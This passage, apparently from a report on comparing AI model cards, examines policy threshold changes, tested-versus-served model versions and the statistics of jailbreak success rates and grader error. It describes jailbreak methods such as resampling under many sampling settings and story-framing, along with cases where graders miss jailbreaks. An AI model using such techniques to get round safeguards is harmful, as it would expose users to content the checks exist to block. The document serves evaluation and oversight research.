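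Readers of successive Anthropic cards need to know which version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy applied to each. Anthropic revised the policy often in 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, after the release of Opus 4.6. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) followed on April 2, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on July 8, shortly before the release of Opus 5. Each version contains a changelog going back to the first policy of September 2023.

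Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists five changes to the policy since the February report. Anthropic updated the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. It also changed the dates that risk reports cover, the rules on redactions, and the arrangements for governance and review.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July threshold for AI research. A model reaches it if two conditions hold:

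- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This is quite different from the 2025 threshold, which concerned the work of one junior researcher. A company could double its pace of progress while still needing all its junior staff. It could also automate junior work without speeding up much, because experiments would still take as long to run. Where a model stands against the old threshold is therefore weak evidence of where it stands against the new one.

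According to Mowshowitz, the new wording of the threshold for novel weapons covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it might help.

OpenAI made large changes to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It reduced four risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical", and removed persuasion from the categories it tracks, leaving that risk to its other policies. Both changes make it harder to compare models over time. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" persuasion risk in 2024, but models assessed under the new framework have no persuasion rating to compare with it. In the remaining categories, a rise from the old "low" to the old "medium" would no longer show, because both are below "High". OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards,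 provided it announced the adjustment publicly.

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025. In February it added recommended security levels for each threshold and an approach to models that might deceive their operators. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company. The first model card to report on manipulation has no earlier result to compare with, so readers can't tell whether the risk is new or Google DeepMind has only just started measuring it.

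For any of these changes, a developer could apply both the old and the new threshold to the same model for one release. Readers would then know whether the new wording had changed the outcome.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

In November 2026, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had reached the revised threshold for AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both findings can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

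In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR had seen a private version, which was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. It thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

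The data don't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. In a companion study of Anthropic's progress up to October, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic card had put the figure at about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to about 1.9.

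The answer also depends on two details in the threshold's wording, the first of which is the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy, in Cotra's summary, refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Progress at Anthropic was relatively slow for part of METR's baseline period. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above the average, a 1.9-fold increase over METR's baseline would be only about a 1.6-fold increase over the policy's.

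The other question is how much of the increase has to come from AI. METR put AI's share at roughly 80% by October 2026, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. If the pace had risen by 90% and AI accounted for 80% of that rise, AI alone would have raised the pace by about 72%, short of a doubling. But as Cotra summarises the policy, the overall doubling only has to be plausibly due to AI, and an 80% share might well meet that requirement.

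Cotra went further than the review and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the unredacted study. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Six weeks earlier, it had reported in the Opus 5.5 card no sustained doubling due to AI.

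Outsiders can check only part of this argument and have to take much of it on trust. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe the important redactions.

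### Have developers quietly weakened their policies?

Critics have accused developers of quietly weakening their policies. It is worth checking separately whether a developer disclosed a policy change and whether the change weakened the policy.

In May 2025, Lovely accused Anthropic of breaking a promise in its first policy, from 2023, to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely pointed out that Anthropic had released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards while its current policy did not define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, it added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but noted that Anthropic had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to ASL-4, and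 had still not defined them.

The documents support part of the charge. Anthropic's main version history did not mention that it had dropped the promise. A marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did discuss the change, so it was disclosed, but where few readers would look. The change also weakened the policy, because Anthropic no longer had to publish those tests before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic disputed that it could change its commitments at any time, because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must propose changes and its board must approve them, in consultation with a separate trust. That process makes careless changes less likely, but it doesn't ensure that the public notices when a change is made.

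Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a similar complaint about the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Under the first version, from 2023, OpenAI was to test both ordinary models and models specially trained for the misuse in question. The revised version required tests of specially trained models only when OpenAI planned to release the weights, and Adler pointed out that OpenAI's list of changes omitted this. The charge of quiet weakening is stronger here because such training can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and a reader who relied on OpenAI's list would not have known that the revision allowed weaker elicitation.

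Anthropic openly listed its August 2026 changes under their own heading near the start of the report. Mowshowitz criticises changing rules when a model is about to test them. He accepts that developers must sometimes relax a rule, because otherwise they would never write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar when a decision is pending. He had already called version 3 of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

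However, the new threshold for AI research doesn't look weaker. In its review of the February report, METR had objected that Anthropic overlooked how AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The revised threshold covers that case, and Anthropic may have crossed the threshold while its models were, it says, still far from replacing its researchers.

The criticism is stronger for novel weapons, because the new wording leaves out some of the ways a model could help. Anthropic's reason is that rare expert talent is the limiting factor in developing such weapons. Mowshowitz finds this reasonable as the main scenario but worries about considering no other. Anthropic applied the test of scarce expertise to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and judged both to be below the threshold. It could answer the criticism by stating whether either model would have reached the February version of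 the threshold.

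## Checking which version of the model was tested

A score describes only the version of the model that produced it. If a developer tests one version and sells another, a comparison between model cards can be invalid even when the prompts, graders and thresholds are the same. A reader should first look for the exact name of the tested version and check whether users can still access it. The reader should then check which safeguards and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) were in place during the tests, and whether the developer repeated the tests after later updates.

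### The name of the tested version

When OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in December 2024, its card included results from some tests that OpenAI had run on an earlier checkpoint. An OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" explained this online, in an exchange reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024). Some readers concluded from the card that OpenAI had made the model worse, because o1 often scored lower than o1-preview, the trial version it replaced.

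Roon's two reasons were that progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write cards more often, and that OpenAI intended the dangerous-capability tests to certify that a model was not dangerous rather than to measure its abilities strictly. Roon added that the earlier checkpoint followed instructions less well and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

Mowshowitz replied that this defeated the purpose of the card, since OpenAI had published results for a substantially weaker model under the name o1. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and got no substantive answer in two days. His objection is strongest for the dangerous-capability tests. A checkpoint that follows instructions badly will fail some tasks that the released model can do, so its low score can't show that the released model is safe. Roon's argument would work only if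 the checkpoint had scored so far below the threshold that the later improvements couldn't have raised the released model to it.

METR had also tested an earlier checkpoint. The card mentioned this, but Mowshowitz assumed from METR's strong results that it had tested the final model. He had spent hours on the card and written a draft before he realised that much of the card described an earlier version of the model.

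OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025), published a month later, is clearer about which versions were tested. It lists a near-final checkpoint and the launched one, and states that they share a base model and differ by small improvements in later training. OpenAI used the near-final checkpoint for red-teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, and the launched one for everything else, so readers know which results to treat with caution.

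In April 2025, a former OpenAI technical employee quoted by the Financial Times called it bad practice to test checkpoints, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That is plausible for o3-mini but hard to reconcile with Roon's account of o1, which attributed the low scores to the weaker checkpoint. A developer could settle such a dispute by running a few of the same tests on both versions.

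One card can also cover several versions. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that a monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from its older model o3 and 2.1% from "a near-final version" of GPT-5 Thinking. Microsoft's red team worked with multiple checkpoints. In April 2026, more than eight months after publishing the card, OpenAI added a section on the model's written reasoning. Readers therefore need to check both the version used in each test and the date of the card.

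### The "pro" setting

A product can also differ from the tested model because of how the developer runs it. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which adds parallel computation, because it considered the ordinary results "strong proxies". It later did the same with GPT-5.5 Pro. For GPT-5, it made an exception for biology, where GPT-5 Thinking was already close to a capability threshold and the extra computation could raise some scores.

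In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro with a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They had noticed the problem after accidentally running GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on biology research tasks. The run cost $6,000 and produced noticeably higher scores, but they found no published safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro to compare with theirs.

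They later corrected their post. Pro was probably the same model with additional software around it, and the practice went back at least to o3-pro. A commenter set out OpenAI's likely reasoning, which is that if a model is safe to release even when malicious users build their own software around it, OpenAI's software can't make it unsafe. This reasoning is sound only if the original tests used about as much effort as Pro does. OpenAI's exception for biology suggests that the company doesn't always assume they did.

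### Fixed snapshots and changing aliases

Once readers know which version the developer tested, they can check whether it is still available through the API, the interface that lets other software call the model. A snapshot's name always refers to the same version, while an alias, such as "gpt-5", is a name that the provider can point to a new version at any time.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while changing the model behind it across ten documented releases. Anthropic and Google also state in their documentation that their aliases move to newer versions. Anyone who tests an alias in May and again in November may be comparing two models. Recording the snapshot's name avoids this, at least until the provider retires the snapshot.

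A model's full name may not identify a single version. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, it kept the July version in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. The August card distinguishes the two versions by month, but a user who knows only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" can't tell which scores apply.

The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts can also save money by running a model at lower numerical precision, which can change its answers. Of the seven hosting companies they studied, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it runs each model.

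### Safeguards, system prompts and settings

A developer can change what users see without changing the model. For the August card, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level safeguards. Sol scored 91.4% on sexual content, compared with 97.0% for the version of GPT-5.5 Instant that it replaced. But OpenAI also applies a filter meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, so users may not have seen more of this content despite the lower score.

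System prompts can change even faster. In spring 2025, after GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, OpenAI withdrew a new version and adjusted the system prompt of the version that remained. Within a short time, users had encountered three different set-ups under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI notes that changing a system prompt has a more limited effect than further training, but the effect can still be serious. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok on X.

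Some changes are accidental. Chauvin and colleagues also describe infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. At their peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody identified them for weeks.

Developers may also test a model at settings that users can't select. OpenAI ran GPT-5's dangerous-capability tests at the highest verbosity the model had learned in training, which was above the "high" setting in the API. This may be sensible for finding the model's limits, but an outsider using the API could get a different score from the same model.

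### Updates after release

The last check is whether the developer repeated its tests after updating the model. OpenAI did so for the October 3, 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant but did not publish the results until October 27. For those 24 days, the latest published scores were for a version that OpenAI had already replaced.

Updates can change a model's safety scores a great deal, and not always for the better. In August 2026, OpenAI reported scores for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. On sexual content involving minors, the launch version scored 82.9%, the May update 99.1% and the June update 93.9%. Chance may explain part of the drop in June. Because the versions differ by up to 16 points, the name "GPT-5.5 Instant" is too vague to identify a baseline.

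The baseline varies between tables in the same card. The refusal tables include the June update, but the prompt injection table stops at the May update and the health table lists only "GPT-5.5 Instant". OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Luna resists prompt injection as well as earlier models do, but the prompt injection table has no score for Luna. A reader who checked the baseline only at the front of the card would miss these gaps.

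OpenAI now publishes separate cards for some updates. Its online list of cards, *Deployment safety*, includes two October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Luna. This is a clear improvement on a single card at launch, though readers can't tell from the list whether OpenAI made other updates without writing them up.

### Tracing a served model to its evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall examined how well providers support all these checks. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs and safety tests. They applied it to nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. By "silent update" they mean an undisclosed change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour. This differs from a silent change, as defined earlier, which affects a test protocol.

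| What the provider offers publicly | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with versions or dates | 9 |
| Release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| Quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to select a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Notes on changed behaviour in existing models | 3 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 |
| Notes on safety-relevant changes | 2 |
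| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| The exact tested snapshot, named in the evaluation | 1, partly |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |
| A way to trace a served model to its evaluation | 0 |

The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8). None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

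Most of these companies publish safety results, including comparisons between versions, but don't clearly show that the model they tested is the one they sell. Anthropic came closest, because it uses fixed model identifiers and states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit because some dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

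The zero in the last row is based on a demanding standard. Abraham and Bucknall wanted outsiders to be able to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters behind an API match those in the evaluation. A model name in the API's response isn't enough, because the provider supplies it. In their scoring notes, they use a looser requirement, that the API model can be connected to a specific evaluation using public information, and Anthropic arguably comes close to meeting it. The zero is therefore best read as a lack of proof that the API model and the tested model match, though for some providers there is useful evidence of a match.

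In their main example, GPT-5, the card calls the tested models "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't identify which snapshot produced the scores. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service, so an auditor also can't tell which revision of them applied to the tested model. A reader can reasonably guess that the dated snapshot was tested, because it has the same date as the card and OpenAI states in the card that the API gives access to the thinking model. But the reader can't confirm this, and one test in the card used a "near-final version", which may differ from the released snapshot.

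It is technically possible to identify versions more reliably. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from its files, and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link they found between a name and a fixed version, though users still have to trust that Replicate runs the version it names.

Terms of service can discourage outsiders from checking for themselves. Abraham and Bucknall count six providers that restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. This shows that competitors can lose access.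 It is weaker evidence of a threat to academic testers, who don't sell rival models, but an unclear clause may still deter them.

The study has other limits. One person scored the providers, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, supported the scores. The co-author did not score the providers independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. In one place the text counts four providers, not three, with notes on changed behaviour. Meta's API was partly closed to outsiders during the study. Many of the cited documents date from May 2026 or earlier, before the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 cards. Because the scorecard covers only public information, a low score is not evidence that a provider failed to test its updates internally.

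### Proposed triggers for disclosure

Regulations often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either term precisely. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

- A capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation. It applies when a change moves benchmark scores beyond a set limit, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a new dangerous capability.
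- A drift trigger requires updated documentation. It applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount.
- A component trigger requires the provider to log the change within a fixed period. It applies to changes in system prompts, filters, tools, computing budgets and other parts around the model.

They also want legal protection for researchers who benchmark models in good faith, because disclosure is of limited use if providers can forbid outsiders from checking it.

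The component trigger looks easiest to apply, because a provider knows when it has edited a system prompt. For the other two triggers, the provider must test the changed model to see whether the change was large enough to matter. Someone also has to choose the limits, and Abraham and Bucknall offer only illustrative ones. They acknowledge that providers could tune their models to the fixed prompts while behaviour on other prompts changed. Rotating the prompts or keeping some private would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

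### Detecting a change from the answers

Outsiders can detect some changes to a model without relying on the developer to disclose them. Chauvin and colleagues do this using only the first token of the model's answers. They send many random prompts, three times each, with the randomness setting ("temperature") as low as possible. Most prompts produce the same token every time. The researchers keep the few that don't, because on these the model's two most likely tokens have almost equal probability. Later they send the same prompts again and compare the first tokens.

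Prompts with two equally likely next tokens are sensitive to small updates because a low temperature magnifies small differences in score. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each appears half the time, and an update then raises one score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises only to 50.5%. At 0.01 it rises to 88%, which a few dozen answers would reveal. A prompt with one clear favourite would not reveal the update, because the model would still choose the same token every time.

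On a benchmark of small, deliberate changes to models, the method performed about as well as the best methods that use log-probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each token is. It cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the model's answers. Chauvin and colleagues also tried it on 131 live services covering 78 models, and found suitable prompts for most of them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by some of the same researchers, reports that log-probabilities can reveal a change as small as a single step of further training. However, many services don't provide them.

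False alarms are a practical problem. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a related test for customers who suspect that a reseller is giving them a cheaper model. The test sends simple requests, such as picking a number from a list, and compares the pattern of answers with that of the genuine model. It had high detection rates in 240 pairings of 16 models, with 250 requests per check at a cost of less than five cents. But its threshold allows a false alarm about one time in 20. Someone who checked an unchanged model every week would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the checks were independent. Different settings can also trigger an alarm when the model is the same.

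An alarm doesn't show what changed or whether the model became less safe, so the tester still has to rerun the safety tests. These methods also need a record of the original model's answers. An outsider who made one on release day could later show that the model had changed since then, but couldn't show that the release-day model was the one tested for the model card. That would require the developer to publish a similar record from the version it tested.

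## Deciding whether two scores can be compared

Even when a reader knows which model versions produced two scores, the scores may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain when two attack success rates can be compared in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They begin with an imagined medical trial in which 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Doctors want to know how future patients would fare, so they use the percentages to estimate survival in a wider population. If the trial had measured survival after two years on one treatment and three years on the other, adding more patients would not make the comparison fair.

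An attack success rate is also an estimate. It estimates how likely attacks are to succeed under a particular threat model, which has three parts:

- The success criteria determine which responses count as undesirable behaviour.
- The distribution of goals describes what attackers ask for, and how often they ask for each thing.
- The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as the number of attempts.

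A test can only approximate its threat model, because it uses a limited list of prompts to represent the goals and a grader that often makes mistakes when applying the success criteria. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore propose that comparing two rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. *Conceptual coherence* requires the difference between the two underlying probabilities to be informative about safety. *Measurement validity* requires each score to measure its own probability accurately.

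Two scores produced by the same procedure aren't always comparable. If the test questions have leaked into the newer model's training data, an identical test no longer measures the same thing. Different procedures can also produce comparable scores. For example, a test for toxic language in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the two results can still be comparable if both follow the same definition of toxicity.

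The paper's examples come from academic jailbreak studies, most of them on older models, but its reasoning also applies to developers' model cards, which report the same kind of rate. The reasoning doesn't apply to red-teaming that only looks for new kinds of failure, because that work doesn't try to measure a rate.

### Repeated attempts and sampling settings

The paper's main example of a failed comparison is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, while an established attack, GCG, succeeded on 31%. But for each request they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and kept the one that looked most harmful. For GCG, which takes 500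 steps to refine a string of characters to add to the request, they collected one response. If a model gives a harmful response one time in 100, a set of 392 responses will contain at least one harmful response about 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment to separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra attempts. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting, and added two higher temperatures. For the 13B model, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under almost all the settings, changing only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random. So most of the advantage that Huang and colleagues found came from combining random settings with many attempts. The 7B model was a partial exception, because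 its single-response rate also rose with temperature.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a study by Chu and colleagues, who gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts each but made the plain request only once as a baseline. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat each plain request 50 times at a high temperature, they got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but the jailbreaks may have added little beyond what repeating the plain request achieves.

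If every prompt is equally hard, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. For *p* = 2% and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A developer that went from one attempt per prompt to ten could report about nine times as many failures for an unchanged model.

The average failure rate isn't enough for the calculation when prompts differ in difficulty, as they usually do. Each of the three hypothetical models below fails 2% of the time on a single attempt, averaged over 100 prompts.

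| How the failures are spread | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| Ten prompts succeed 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| Two prompts always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If attempts are independent, applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to the average single-attempt success rate, p, gives the highest possible success rate over k attempts. The true rate can be anywhere between that and p. To convert a score from one number of attempts to another, readers need the success rate for each prompt, which model cards rarely include. An attacker that learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, because its attempts aren't independent.

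The spread of difficulty also explains why Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates diverged. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. The average success rate per attempt stayed about the same, but more prompts could succeed given enough attempts.

Changing the number of attempts per prompt can reverse a ranking. Suppose that model A fails 2% of the time on every prompt, and model B always fails on three prompts in 100 and never on the others. With one attempt per prompt, A looks safer, with a failure rate of 2% against B's 3%. With ten attempts, B looks safer, because A fails at least once on about 18% of prompts while B still fails on 3%. Both results are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the threat model is a casual user who asks once or someone who keeps trying.

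*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind between two attacks on Vicuna, an older open-weight model. An attack that repeatedly reworded the request, using up to 25 responses, succeeded on 64% of requests. One that set the request inside a fictional story, using only one response, succeeded on 32%. When both could use up to five responses, the rewording attack succeeded on 16% and the story attack on 66%. The new limit also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. The test had only 50 requests, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment.

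Sometimes a reader can draw a conclusion despite different attempt budgets, because ten attempts succeed on at least as many prompts as the first attempt alone. If the old card reports 5% for one attempt and the new card reports 2% for ten, the new model did better, provided that the prompts and grader are the same and the first of the ten attempts is as strong as the old single one. If the model with the higher rate also had the larger budget, the reader can't tell from the rates alone which model did better.

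Test conditions also include the model's settings, such as whether reasoning is switched on. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested its behaviour on other subjects. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. If a developer tested one release with reasoning and the next without it, the two scores would measure different things, even if every prompt stayed the same.

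### Whether the prompts represent the harm

A high success rate may mean only that the prompts were harmless. Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten prompts about "political activities" forbidden by OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined these prompts and judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, such as help to build an AI system for lobbying, but gave too little detail for the model to do it.

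Removing harmless prompts from a test of harmful answers improves the test, but later scores can no longer be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to five of 100 prompts and helps with ten harmless requests that the test wrongly counts as failures. Its failure rate is 15%. If the developer drops those ten prompts, the same model's failure rate is 5 out of 90, or 5.6%.

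The mix of subjects matters in the same way. A model that fails on 2% of cyber prompts and 10% of harassment prompts has an overall failure rate of 6% if the test is half of each, and 3.6% if it is four-fifths cyber. If the cards report each category separately, a reader can correct for this by applying one mix to both models' category scores and recalculating the totals.

Comparing the categories with each other is harder because a developer might write easy prompts for one kind of harm and very demanding ones for another. A higher failure rate for adult content than for crime therefore doesn't show that the model is more vulnerable there. But Chouldechova and colleagues note that if the prompts in each category reflect what real users ask, the rates do show how often each kind of failure occurs in use.

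### How grader errors move a score

Two figures describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, then on average:

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate

If a model truly fails 5% of the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%, the observed failure rate is 4.5% + 2.85% = 7.35%. If the developer improves the grader and its false-positive rate falls to 1%, the observed rate falls to 4.5% + 0.95% = 5.45%. The model card would show about a quarter fewer failures even though the model hadn't changed.

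These error rates are low for current graders. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) checked six published graders against human labels on two sets of responses. The best grader, JADES, had false-positive rates of 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a grader with a false-positive rate of 3.9% and a sensitivity of 90% would report 4.8%, and about four in five of its flags would be false alarms. False positives matter most for the safest models, which have few real failures. However, graders should make fewer mistakes on the plain refusals that these models often give, and the set where JADES had the 3.9% rate contained no refusals.

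Missed failures distort scores in the other direction. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a project that measures how well models resist jailbreaks, compared its automated grading with human labels on 600 responses. The two agreed 89.0% of the time, but the automated grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber. If a model had a true failure rate of 5% in both fields and the grader raised no false alarms, the observed rates would be about 3.4% in biology and 4.4% in cyber.

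A reader who knows the grader's error rates can undo their effect by rearranging the formula:

*p* = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This correction gives the true rate of 5% for both observed rates in the example: (7.35 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3) and (5.45 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1). Epidemiologists have used it for imperfect medical tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to AI graders and adds a method for calculating confidence intervals.

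The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the grader's error rates, which require labelling responses by hand. If a developer checks 200 acceptable responses and finds that the grader wrongly flagged six, the estimated false-positive rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 5.4%. Over that range, an observed rate of 7.35% corresponds to a true rate of anything from 2.3% to 7.5%. The corrected figure is less biased than the raw one, but too uncertain to settle a comparison between two similar models.

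### When the same grader treats two models differently

Using one grader for both models removes the problem only if its error rates are the same for both. The false positives then cancel in the difference between the two scores, as Kaplan argues, but the measured difference is still smaller than the true one. If the true failure rate falls from 5% to 3% and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%, the observed rate falls from 7.35% to 5.61%. The direction is correct, but a 40% reduction in failures appears as a 24% reduction.

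If the grader's error rates differ between two systems, the scores can even rank them in the wrong order. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly. For the first system, the grader catches 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the acceptable responses, so the observed failure rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the observed rate is 60%. If a developer published only the grader's overall accuracy, readers could not tell that grading errors had produced the 14-point gap.

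This can happen between releases because a new model often answers in a different style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreak study in which graders often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but seldom made that mistake with other models. If a developer trained its next model to drop that style, the measured failure rate would fall without any gain in safety.

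*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives direct evidence that graders' error rates vary with the model being graded. The study uses more than 6,000 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On plain harmful requests, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, one widely used grader was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for Gemma 27B. The title overstates how bad graders are in general. People labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged as harmful, so the easy refusals were missing, and the four graders tested are older than the models developers now use. The study still shows that a grader validated on one model's answers may perform differently on another's.

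Measuring a grader's error rates on one model and applying them to the next is therefore risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tried this on questions from a general knowledge and reasoning test. In one subject, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates indicated, with apparent confidence, that the better model was worse. The error grows as the gap between the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate narrows, because the correction divides by that gap. Fiedler recommends estimating the gap separately for each model and checking that the two estimates agree before sharing a correction. To do this, a developer would have to label some responses from both the old and new models by hand.

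### What happens when only the grader changes

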